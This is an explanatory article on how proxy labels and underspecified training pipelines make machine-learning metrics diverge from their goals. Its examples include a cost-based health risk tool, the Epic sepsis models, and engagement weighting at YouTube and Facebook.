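# Underspecification and proxy metrics in machine learning: why optimised metrics diverge from the intended goal

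## Goals, metrics and models: two ways a good score can mislead

In machine learning, developers fit a computer program to examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. They judge the program by a number, such as the share of X-rays it classifies correctly or the minutes users spend on the videos it picks, but they usually want something else, such as earlier treatment or viewers who are glad they watched. A good score can mislead them in two ways. It may measure the wrong thing, because they had to use a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for what they wanted. Or it may not determine which of many differently behaving models the training process returns, a condition that *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls underspecification.

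### From a goal to a predictor

Suppose a hospital has a small team of nurses who can phone patients, visit them and sort out their appointments, and it wants to offer this help to the patients who need it most. This is the goal, meaning what the designers want the system to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it.

The hospital has years of records, with ages, diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, but no record of need. The team therefore decides to train the model to predict whether a patient had an unplanned admission to this hospital in the following twelve months. The recorded outcome that a model learns to predict is called the label. Here the label is also a proxy metric, because the team uses it in place of need.

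For each past patient, the program outputs a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of admission. A formula called the loss assigns a penalty based on how far the estimate is from what happened. With squared loss, a common choice, an output of 0.8 for a patient who was admitted gets a penalty of (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, while an output of 0.1 for the same patient gets 0.81. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until the average penalty over the training patients is small. The formula does not include the hospital's reasons for wanting the predictions.

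The pipeline is the whole procedure, from the choice of records to the final check. Each run produces a predictor, which is a single trained model. A modern pipeline usually involves chance, because the weights start at random values and the examples arrive in random order. A number called the random seed determines these choices, so running the same pipeline on the same records with a different seed produces a somewhat different predictor.

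### What a held-out test guarantees

A program that had merely memorised its training patients would have a tiny loss and be useless on anyone new. To catch this, the team sets aside a random part of the records before training, say 10,000 patients, and runs the finished predictor on them. The measure at this stage need not be the training loss. Suppose the team simply counts mistakes. Of the 10,000 patients 1,000 had an admission; the predictor misses 300 of those and wrongly flags 300 of the others, so its error is 6%. (A program that flagged nobody would have an error of 10%, which is worth remembering whenever someone quotes an error rate on its own.)

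In symbols, the empirical error of a predictor $f$ on $n$ held-out patients is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a patient's record, $y_i$ the label, and $\ell$ the penalty, here 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The hospital cares about a different quantity, the expected error $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, which is the average over the whole population that the patients come from. Nobody can observe it directly. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study of what test scores can support, give three conditions that together let the empirical error serve as an estimate of the expected error. The test data must be independent of the model, so they cannot have played a part in training. Each test case must be an independent draw from one fixed distribution. And there must be enough of them. With 10,000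 patients and an error of 6%, ordinary sampling error is about half a percentage point either way; with 100 patients it would be nearly five points, which is not much of a test.

A team can easily break the independence condition by trying many models on the same held-out patients and keeping the best one, because the test data then helps choose the model. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives an extreme example in which $k$ predictors guess at random and those that happen to beat 50% on a test set of $n$ cases are combined by majority vote. The vote is still random guessing, yet its test score beats 50% by a margin that grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. If the team instead fixes a list of $k$ models before looking at any score, the gap between test error and true error grows only like $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. For a thousand models, $k$ is 1,000 but $\log k$ is only about 7. The voting example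 is a worst case, and Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that some reuse of test data leaves the inference valid, though it can widen the error bounds considerably.

When the conditions hold, the held-out score is a strong result. D'Amour and colleagues describe it as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution. It therefore doesn't guarantee performance on any particular input or on data from a different distribution.

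The contract covers only the average error across all patients, so it doesn't guarantee the same accuracy for any particular patient or group. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 test patients speak little English, and the predictor is wrong about 150 of them, or 30%. If it is wrong about 450 of the other 9,500, the overall error is still 6%.

"The same distribution" means more patients of the kind already in the records. If the hospital takes over a clinic in another part of town, with older patients and different record-keeping habits, the predictor will be used on data that differ from its training data. This difference is called a distribution shift. The predictor may still do perfectly well at the clinic, but the held-out score gives no assurance that it will.

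The test also has a limit that careful sampling cannot remove. It compares predictions with labels, and the held-out labels come from the same records as the training labels.

### When the label is not the need

Two of the hospital's patients have equally bad heart disease. One lives ten minutes away and comes in whenever she is short of breath. The other lives an hour away, has no car, and stays at home when he is short of breath. The records show an admission for her and none for him. A predictor that forecast the label perfectly would get a perfect held-out score while sending the nurses to her and not to him. More data would only make the predictor better at forecasting admissions.

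*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a study by Mullainathan and Obermeyer that looked for the factors in medical records that best predicted a future stroke. Among the strongest were accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy, none of which makes sense as a cause of stroke. The records listed strokes as billing codes, which patients received only after going to a doctor and getting the right tests. Thomas and Uminsky interpret this to mean that the model was largely picking out people who use a lot of health care. The implausible predictors revealed this fault in the label, which could have gone unnoticed if all the predictors had been plausible risk factors.

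People who write about such cases usually cite Goodhart's law, which began as a narrower observation about monetary policy. Around 1970, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, estimated how the amount of money that people and firms hold depends on incomes and interest rates, and found the relation quite stable. The Bank used this as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending, since interest rates alone should then be enough to control the amount of money. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that the limits were dropped in 1971 and that his equation for broad money (the measure that includes interest-bearing deposits) broke down within a couple of years of his estimating it. Critics blamed lax monetary policy. Goodhart thought the change of regime explained much of the breakdown, because banks that were now free to compete offered far better rates on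 deposits, so people held more money than the old relation implied. Similar equations were failing in most developed countries, and he noticed that the worst failure was almost always in the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

Goodhart put this in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the proceedings the next year, and one of its bibliographies identifies the paper as "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces the original wording, in which any regular pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His 1997 retelling drops the "tend to". The best-known version is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from *'Improving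 ratings'* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant remark that people have interpreted the law so broadly that it may no longer be clear what the term means.

Thomas and Uminsky connect Goodhart's law to machine learning by observing that training a model means adjusting it to improve a number. A measure is therefore the target by definition, even if no manager has set a quota and no user is trying to game the system. They conclude that machine learning heightens the risks of optimising metrics.

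The observation is right, but it shows only that the precondition of Goodhart's law is always present in training. How much damage follows depends on how well the proxy tracks the goal and how hard the builders optimise it, which the mathematical versions of the law address. The hospital's case also differs from Goodhart's, in which a relation that had held broke down after the banks changed their conduct. Admissions were a poor measure of need from the start for the patient without a car, who had changed nothing, and training reproduced that gap.

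### When two models score the same

Now suppose the label is accurate because clinicians visit every patient on file and always correctly assess how much help each one needs. The team uses these assessments to train a predictor that flags patients above a certain level of need, and runs the pipeline twice with different random seeds. Both resulting predictors have a held-out error of 6%.

Doctors at this hospital order a monthly blood test for nearly every patient with serious heart disease and for hardly anyone else, so the severity of a patient's heart disease and the number of blood tests in their record are almost perfectly correlated. A model can rely on either and get the same score. Suppose model A relies mostly on the diagnosis and the test results, and model B mostly on the number of tests. The loss and the held-out score give no reason to prefer A over B, and the random seed determined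 which one training produced.

Then the hospital takes over the clinic across town, where doctors order blood tests only when a patient complains. Of 100 patients there who need help, model A flags 70, about the same as at the hospital. Model B flags only 20, because sick patients at the clinic have few tests on file. If the team had happened to deploy B, the score would not have shown this problem in advance.

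The numbers in the example are made up, but the pattern occurs in real systems. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe a pipeline that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. They trained models that differed only in the random seed and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance on those images varied more between seeds than the standard test suggested it would. They describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. The hospital in the example wanted a model that would work at any clinic, but its pipeline enforced only accuracy on its own patients.

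Distribution shift alone does not explain why model B fails at the clinic when model A works. Models often do worse in new places, but a shift that hurt every well-scoring model would have hurt both. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this problem from structural conflict, in which the best possible held-out score requires relying on a pattern that will not hold in use, so a model that ignored the pattern would have to score worse. The hospital example involves no such conflict, because model A works at the clinic without scoring any worse at the hospital. The pipeline could produce model A, but it has no criterion for choosing A over B.

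### Why fixing one leaves the other

The hospital with perfect assessments had the right metric but an undetermined model. A model can also be fully determined when the metric is wrong. An example is a linear model that replaces the elaborate one and predicts the admissions label from a weighted sum of a few dozen entries in the record. With thousands of patients and no redundant entries, exactly one set of weights minimises the squared loss, so every run gives the same predictor whatever the seed, but that predictor still misses the man without a car.

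The two failures are therefore independent, and a remedy for one does little for the other. Training fifty models with different seeds will not reveal that admissions are a poor proxy for need, because all fifty learn from the same label. The team could also switch to a better label and still not know whether it got model A or model B. A hospital that trained a complex model on admissions could easily have both failures at once.

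The two problems are harder to separate once a team starts making repairs. D'Amour and Heller recommend writing stress tests, which check required behaviours that the held-out score does not measure, and then improving models against them. Each stress test is itself a measure, and it becomes a target when a team trains against it.

Anyone who builds or audits such a system meets these problems in a rough order, though developers of language models face them all at once. The team first chooses the outcome to predict or, for a service that recommends posts and videos, the signal to rank by. It then checks whether that proxy tracks the goal and decides how hard to optimise it. After settling on the metric, the team can ask whether the held-out score also determines the model's behaviour, probe the pipeline with different seeds and stress tests, and choose among the models that score alike.

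## Choosing the outcome a model is trained to predict

The hospital team in the example trained its model to predict unplanned admissions because the records happened to contain them. It could have first decided which quantity it wanted to know about each patient, then listed the recorded outcomes that could stand for it. It could then have found out how each outcome comes to be recorded and compared the candidates with a measure from another source. These steps don't involve machine learning, but they can change who gets the nurses' help more than any improvement to the model.

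### From a quantity to a record

"Need" could mean how ill a patient is, how likely the patient is to have a crisis in the coming year, or how much the patient would gain from a nurse's help. A man with severe heart disease ranks high by the first definition but low by the third if his daughter already manages his medicines and appointments. A team that doesn't choose a definition early will tend to train the model to predict whichever database column has the fewest missing values.

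Obermeyer's (2023) slides on testing for heart attacks, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, distinguish the medical event from the variable that represents it in a dataset. The event is a blockage in the coronary arteries that kills heart muscle. Obermeyer offers two candidates for the variable: troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and ST-elevation, a pattern on an electrocardiogram. He also asks how one would get the data with an unlimited budget. Any team can use that exercise to describe the ideal measurement and then see how far each available one falls short.

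For the nurses' programme, the candidate outcomes might include admissions, total spending, emergency spending, the number of chronic illnesses that flared up during the year, and laboratory results such as blood sugar. A video service makes the same kind of choice when it ranks by clicks or viewing time. For each candidate, the team should ask who had to do what for it to be recorded. An admission is recorded only if a patient travels to the hospital and a doctor decides to keep them there, and a blood sugar reading only if somebody orders the test.

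The period over which an outcome is measured also matters. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe a case that Human Rights Watch reported from Britain's Universal Credit benefits system, which calculated monthly income over a rolling one-month window. Even with correct payment data, a claimant whose £1,000 monthly wage arrived on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so receive less in May.

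Finally, the team needs a comparison measure from a different process. Clinicians could visit and assess a few hundred randomly chosen patients. The team would then check whether patients with the same predicted risk are equally ill, both overall and within groups such as people who live far from the hospital. The group check is needed because a label can track need well on average but badly for one group.

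Comparing a model's scores with a measure that shares the label's faults reveals little about those faults. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Jacobs and Wallach note that its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests. That agreement would not show whether people were falsely arrested or committed crimes without being arrested.

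### Construct validity

Social scientists face the same problem because they can't measure intelligence or social class directly. They call such a quantity a construct, and they call the degree to which a measure captures it construct validity. Jacobs and Wallach argue that computer scientists tend to treat the construct and its measure as the same thing, which makes it hard to notice when the two differ.

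They also ask for reliability, meaning that similar inputs give similar measurements at different times. One of their examples is Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience. A model that rated him from changes in pupils' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching very rarely changes that much in a year, so something other than his effectiveness must have changed his rating. A reliable measure can still be wrong. For example, insurers record spending quite consistently, but spending may be a poor guide to illness.

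Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, and the use of care costs to measure care needs illustrates several of them. Cost has face validity, meaning that it looks plausible, because sicker people generally cost more. Content validity requires a measure to cover what is relevant to the construct and nothing else. Cost does badly on this because spending also reflects a patient's access to care. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with validated measures of the same construct. Researchers check discriminant validity by looking for correlations that the construct does not explain. A measure has predictive validity if it is related to relevant facts that were not used to build it, and hypothesis validity if it supports known findings about the construct. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the measure.

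Predictive validity is different from a good held-out score, though the two are easily confused. The held-out test of a cost model compares predicted cost with actual cost, whereas a test of predictive validity might compare predicted cost with blood pressure. Jacobs and Wallach also insist that validity is a matter of degree, so a team that works through the list can support its choice of label but can't prove it valid. Others have applied the framework to newer systems. For example, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to language models that act as judges.

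### A cost label for health needs

Many American health systems run programmes much like the one in the hospital example and use commercial software to find patients for them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited a widely used tool in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had access that outsiders rarely get, including the software's inputs and scores, the label, and the patients' later outcomes.

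The data covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. For each patient and year, the software calculated a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, using age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs but not race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending during the year being scored. The hospital automatically marked patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and it asked the doctors of patients above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

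The researchers used the hospital's electronic health records to measure illness separately from spending. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions and examined test results that reflect the severity of common diseases: blood pressure, long-term blood sugar, cholesterol, and markers of kidney failure and anaemia. They compared Black and White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8. The test results also showed that Black patients were sicker at any given score.

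These measures also depend partly on access to care, since patients must make a visit to be diagnosed. But Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year compared with 4.9), so missing diagnoses are more likely to have hidden part of the gap than to have created it.

The researchers then simulated a programme without the gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th-percentile cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of the group that would automatically get extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

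### How accurate cost predictions missed illness

The software did its assigned task well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same: $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5%. Write $R$ for the score, $C$ for the later cost and $H$ for the burden of illness. For cost, the group averages at a given score nearly matched,

$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx \mathbb{E}[C \mid R, \text{White}],$$

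while for illness they did not:

$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{Black}] > \mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{White}].$$

Both can be true because, on average, $1,801 a year less was spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition adds $2,000 to a White patient's yearly bill and $1,600 to a Black patient's. A correct forecast of $8,000 then fits a White patient with four conditions or a Black patient with five. As with the admissions label, even a perfect forecast would reproduce the difference. Leaving race out of the inputs didn't help, because the distortion was in the label.

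Obermeyer and colleagues could not determine why spending differed between Black and White patients. Less was spent on surgery and specialists for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but poorer patients can still find it hard to reach a clinic or get time off work. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust doctors less. The choice of label hardly depends on which explanation is right, because any of them would make cost an unreliable measure of need.

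Cost was an understandable choice because the programme existed partly to save money, insurers already had the figures, and the Society of Actuaries used cost prediction to judge the accuracy of the ten most widely used tools. A developer who tested the model thoroughly by industry standards would have found little wrong with it.

### Retraining on other labels

To find out how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. They trained on a random two-thirds of the data and tested on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

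| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the others. The model trained on chronic conditions found nearly as much avoidable cost as the model trained on total cost, but the share of Black patients among those it selected was almost twice as high. A team that compared the models only on cost and illness could therefore have concluded that the choice of label mattered little.

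The 26.7% is well below the simulation's 46.5%, but the simulation used illnesses that the patients turned out to have, which a model has to predict. A fair test of retraining compares the 26.7% with the new total-cost model's 14.1%.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data of about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together they kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. That is an unusually large improvement from changing a single column, though it is only one measure of bias, calculated on the company's data, and the researchers still had to build the change into a working product.

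### When the record depends on a clinician

A diagnosis seems closer to illness than a bill does, but it too depends on what patients and doctors did. The stroke study described earlier, in which a past colonoscopy helped to predict a stroke, comes from Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*. If we ignore false diagnoses, then for a patient with record $x$,

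$$P(\text{recorded stroke} \mid x) = P(\text{stroke} \mid x) \times P(\text{recorded} \mid \text{stroke}, x).$$

People who have had a colonoscopy can be more likely to have a stroke recorded even if they are no more likely to have one, because they tend to seek medical care. Suppose regular clinic-goers and people who avoid doctors both have a 2% risk of stroke, but 90% of the clinic-goers' strokes are recorded and only 60% of the others'. The recorded rates are then 1.8% and 1.2%, so a model that fits the records perfectly will rate the clinic-goers' risk as 50% higher.

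A colonoscopy on the list of predictors is a good reason to find out how strokes came to be recorded in the data. It does not prove that the label is faulty, because a predictor need not be a cause. Mullainathan and Obermeyer stress that health data contain errors in both the inputs and the outcomes, and warn that an algorithm can magnify existing errors as well as reproduce them.

Predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, adds a problem of timing. Epic Systems, one of the largest US health technology companies, sells a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version. Researchers usually judge such models by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen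 patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), a critique of predictive tools in general, reports that Epic claimed an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation, an independent test on patients whose data had not been used to develop the model. They found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

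Even 0.63 may overstate the model's performance. Doctors who suspect sepsis order cultures and antibiotics, and the first version used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because the doctor had already acted. An alert is no use by then. When Kamran and colleagues (2024) counted only the predictions made before treatment began, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, as summarised in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).

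Epic has since stopped selling the one-size-fits-all first version, and it released a second version in 2022. The second version combines many decision trees, and each health system trains it on its own patients, using the Sepsis-3 clinical definition as the label. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. Counting only predictions made up to the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis (an order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test), its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

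That is a real improvement, but the label may not be the only cause, because Epic also changed the type of model and the training data. False alarms also remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

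The new label still depends on what doctors do. Under Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, a patient counts as a case only if organ dysfunction occurs around the time of a suspected infection. Wong and colleagues inferred suspicion from a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated is therefore labelled as not having sepsis, and the model is not penalised for missing them. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that an alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that later make the patient a case, which would inflate the model's accuracy. The rate of sepsis did not change after the new version was introduced, so the effect was probably small, but the older model had already been sending alerts at all four sites.

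Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by running the second version silently at a Massachusetts health system, where no clinician saw the scores. They then judged the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis, across 198,494 hospital visits:

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (the training label) | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
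| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The last column uses the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms for each definition. The model has its highest AUROC on SEP-1, a definition it was not trained on, but its flags are most often correct under Sepsis-3, partly because more patients meet that definition. A hospital can therefore get three different answers about the model's accuracy from the same predictions.

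Results barely changed when Dutta and colleagues kept only the predictions made before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. When they kept only those made before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. They still conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. That conclusion seems too favourable if the lactate order is the moment a doctor first suspects sepsis. Wong and colleagues, who used a different method, found hardly any drop at that point, so the question is still open.

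### Whether to predict at all

A team could follow the whole procedure, find an excellent label, and still face the objection that it should not be making the decision this way. Wang and colleagues raise this objection to what they call predictive optimisation, the use of machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight in detail, including COMPAS and Optum's ImpactPro, which they identify as the product with the cost label. They describe seven recurring flaws, only one of which is a poor label, and argue that redesign cannot easily remove them. They therefore want such systems treated as illegitimate by default, so that developers must show a system is not harmful before using it.

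Wang and colleagues' most important argument about the choice of label is about the gap between predicting an outcome and improving it. They report that they found no real policy problem in their analysis where a forecast is all you need. Advocates of prediction like the example of an umbrella, where a forecast is enough because carrying one doesn't affect the rain. But when a court sets a higher bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend, the higher bail can itself make reoffending more likely. All four critics have since joined Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) on a working paper about this gap, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*.

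Care programmes also select patients by need, although the goal is to find those who would benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding these patients is a causal question, and that health systems avoid it by assuming that the neediest patients benefit most. Even a perfect measure of illness would leave that assumption untested. A programme using one would still send a nurse to a very ill man whose daughter already manages his care, though he might gain little from the visit.

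Obermeyer and colleagues, however, maintain that label biases are fixable. The 84% reduction supports them, and it required no new statistical technique, only a different outcome for the same model. They can also ask what would replace the software. Doctors had the final say over most enrolments at the hospital they studied, and 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected little of the software's bias, but they were working from its scores, so this does not show how they would have chosen without it.

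Wang and colleagues reply that simple formulas people can work out by hand do about as well as machine learning on a range of tasks, and that officials can test and improve ordinary rules. This is a fair argument against needless complexity, but whoever tests a formula must still choose an outcome, or label, to test it against.

There is good evidence that a better label can correct a measurement error. Showing that the people selected end up better off requires a comparison with similar people who were not selected, and there is little such evidence for the sepsis models. Dutta and colleagues know of one study that suggests a benefit from Epic's model, with 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital after the alerts began. However, the study identified sepsis patients by billing codes. If staff watching for sepsis began to record milder cases, the death rate among recorded cases would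 have fallen even if the alerts had saved nobody.

The proof required before using a model should depend on what happens to the people it gets wrong. In the nurses' programme, a mistaken flag mostly leads to an unnecessary phone call, though a missed patient may suffer more. At a bail hearing, someone wrongly flagged can be kept in jail. Wang and colleagues accept that the justification required varies with the application, and their presumption against prediction is much more convincing for detention than for offers of help.

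## Choosing what a recommender ranks by

A service that recommends posts or videos also has to choose what to predict, and it usually predicts several actions the user might take, such as clicking, watching, replying or sharing. The industry calls these actions engagement. The service combines the predictions for each post into a single score. It logs all of these actions, so it doesn't have the hospital's problem of missing records, but it has to decide how much each action should count.

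### From predicted actions to an ordered feed

For each user $u$ and candidate post $x$, a model estimates the probability $P(a \mid u, x)$ that the user will take action $a$. The service multiplies each probability by a weight $w_a$ and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}(u, x) = \sum_a w_a \, P(a \mid u, x).$$

The recommender then shows the posts with the highest scores first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's algorithm used ten such predictions in April 2023, including the chance that a user would retweet a tweet, reply to it, or linger on it for at least two minutes.

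Suppose the service can show a user either a cousin's wedding photo or a post attacking a politician. The first three columns of numbers are predicted probabilities, and the last two are scores under two sets of weights.

| Post | Like | Emoji reaction | Long comment | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 5, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
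| Attack on a politician | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 1.28 |

With equal weights, the wedding photo ranks first. If a like is worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a long comment 30, which is close to the scale Facebook adopted in 2018, the same predictions put the attack first by a wide margin.

Engineers can test the predictions on held-out data, for instance by checking whether users comment about 3% of the time when the model predicts a 3% chance. They can't test the weights this way. The logs record whether someone commented but not how valuable the comment was to anyone, so even a perfect model of user behaviour wouldn't determine what the weights should be.

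### Watch time at YouTube

In 2011 YouTube's engineers set its recommender to maximise clicks, and views rose sharply. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* recounts that the team then noticed users were often switching quickly between videos instead of finishing long ones. A click mostly reflects what a viewer expects from the title and thumbnail, before seeing any of the video.

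In March 2012 YouTube changed its suggested videos to favour those that kept people watching. In a blog post later that year, the company said that ranking by views had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, for example with thumbnails showing cleavage. It argued that longer viewing was a sign that viewers were happier with what they had found, and that it gave video makers more chances to earn money. YouTube wanted to lengthen the whole viewing session, so a suggestion also got credit for whatever the viewer watched next. In October the company extended the change to search, where views and likes had been the main ranking factors, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched* (2012).

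YouTube described the results positively, as "less clicking, more watching". The new ranking had raised the new metric, but that doesn't establish whether viewers were happier. Someone may watch for three hours because the videos are excellent or because it is hard to stop, and the company offered no measure of happiness apart from viewers' behaviour on the site.

YouTube later added other signals. Fortune (2019) reports that it changed the recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured partly through viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2019 it also had a metric called "quality watch time", which suggests that it considered some watch time less valuable than the rest.

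### Points for interaction at Facebook

In 2016, Facebook added five emoji reactions (love, haha, wow, sad and angry) to the "like" button, and in 2017 its ranking algorithm began to count each of them as five likes. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so suggests that the post made a stronger impression, according to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post report based on internal documents.

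A strong impression can be a bad one. One employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts could open "the door to more spam/abuse/clickbait inadvertently", and a colleague replied that this was possible. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* rightly objects to the Post's headline, because Facebook gave the extra weight to all five emojis rather than singling out anger. Its mistake was to treat anger the same as love. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, even encouraged users to click "angry" to signal dislike, although doing so would make Facebook show them more of the same.

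In January 2018 Facebook announced a larger change, a metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passively consuming media was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he said he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. Facebook was publicly giving less importance to time spent, which YouTube had adopted six years earlier as a sign of happiness. Facebook also made the change for a reason it publicised less, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal report based on leaked documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave altogether.

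Staff set the weights in little more than a month. According to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on internal documents from the same whistleblower, they surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write as a result. On the final scale, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, an RSVP to an event 15 (30 in Hagey and Horwitz's account), and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

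A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different tokens (roughly, words), whether it was a condolence or an insult. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the document doesn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, the metric lacked content validity, because quarrels that few people would call meaningful received full scores.

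The change helped engagement. Internal tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

Other warnings followed. A research memo from November 2018 found that links to BuzzFeed, an online publisher, and to 13 other publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Political parties in several European countries told the company that they had switched to more negative posts to keep their reach.

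Facebook lowered the weight of the angry reaction slowly. In 2018 it cut the weight of every emoji reaction to that of four likes. In 2019 staff proposed different weights for different emojis, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute. In 2020 it cut all of them to 1.5 likes, and that September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Staff had also considered 0.5 for anger. According to a planning document that Metz quotes, they consulted the communications team on which number would be more "externally defendable".

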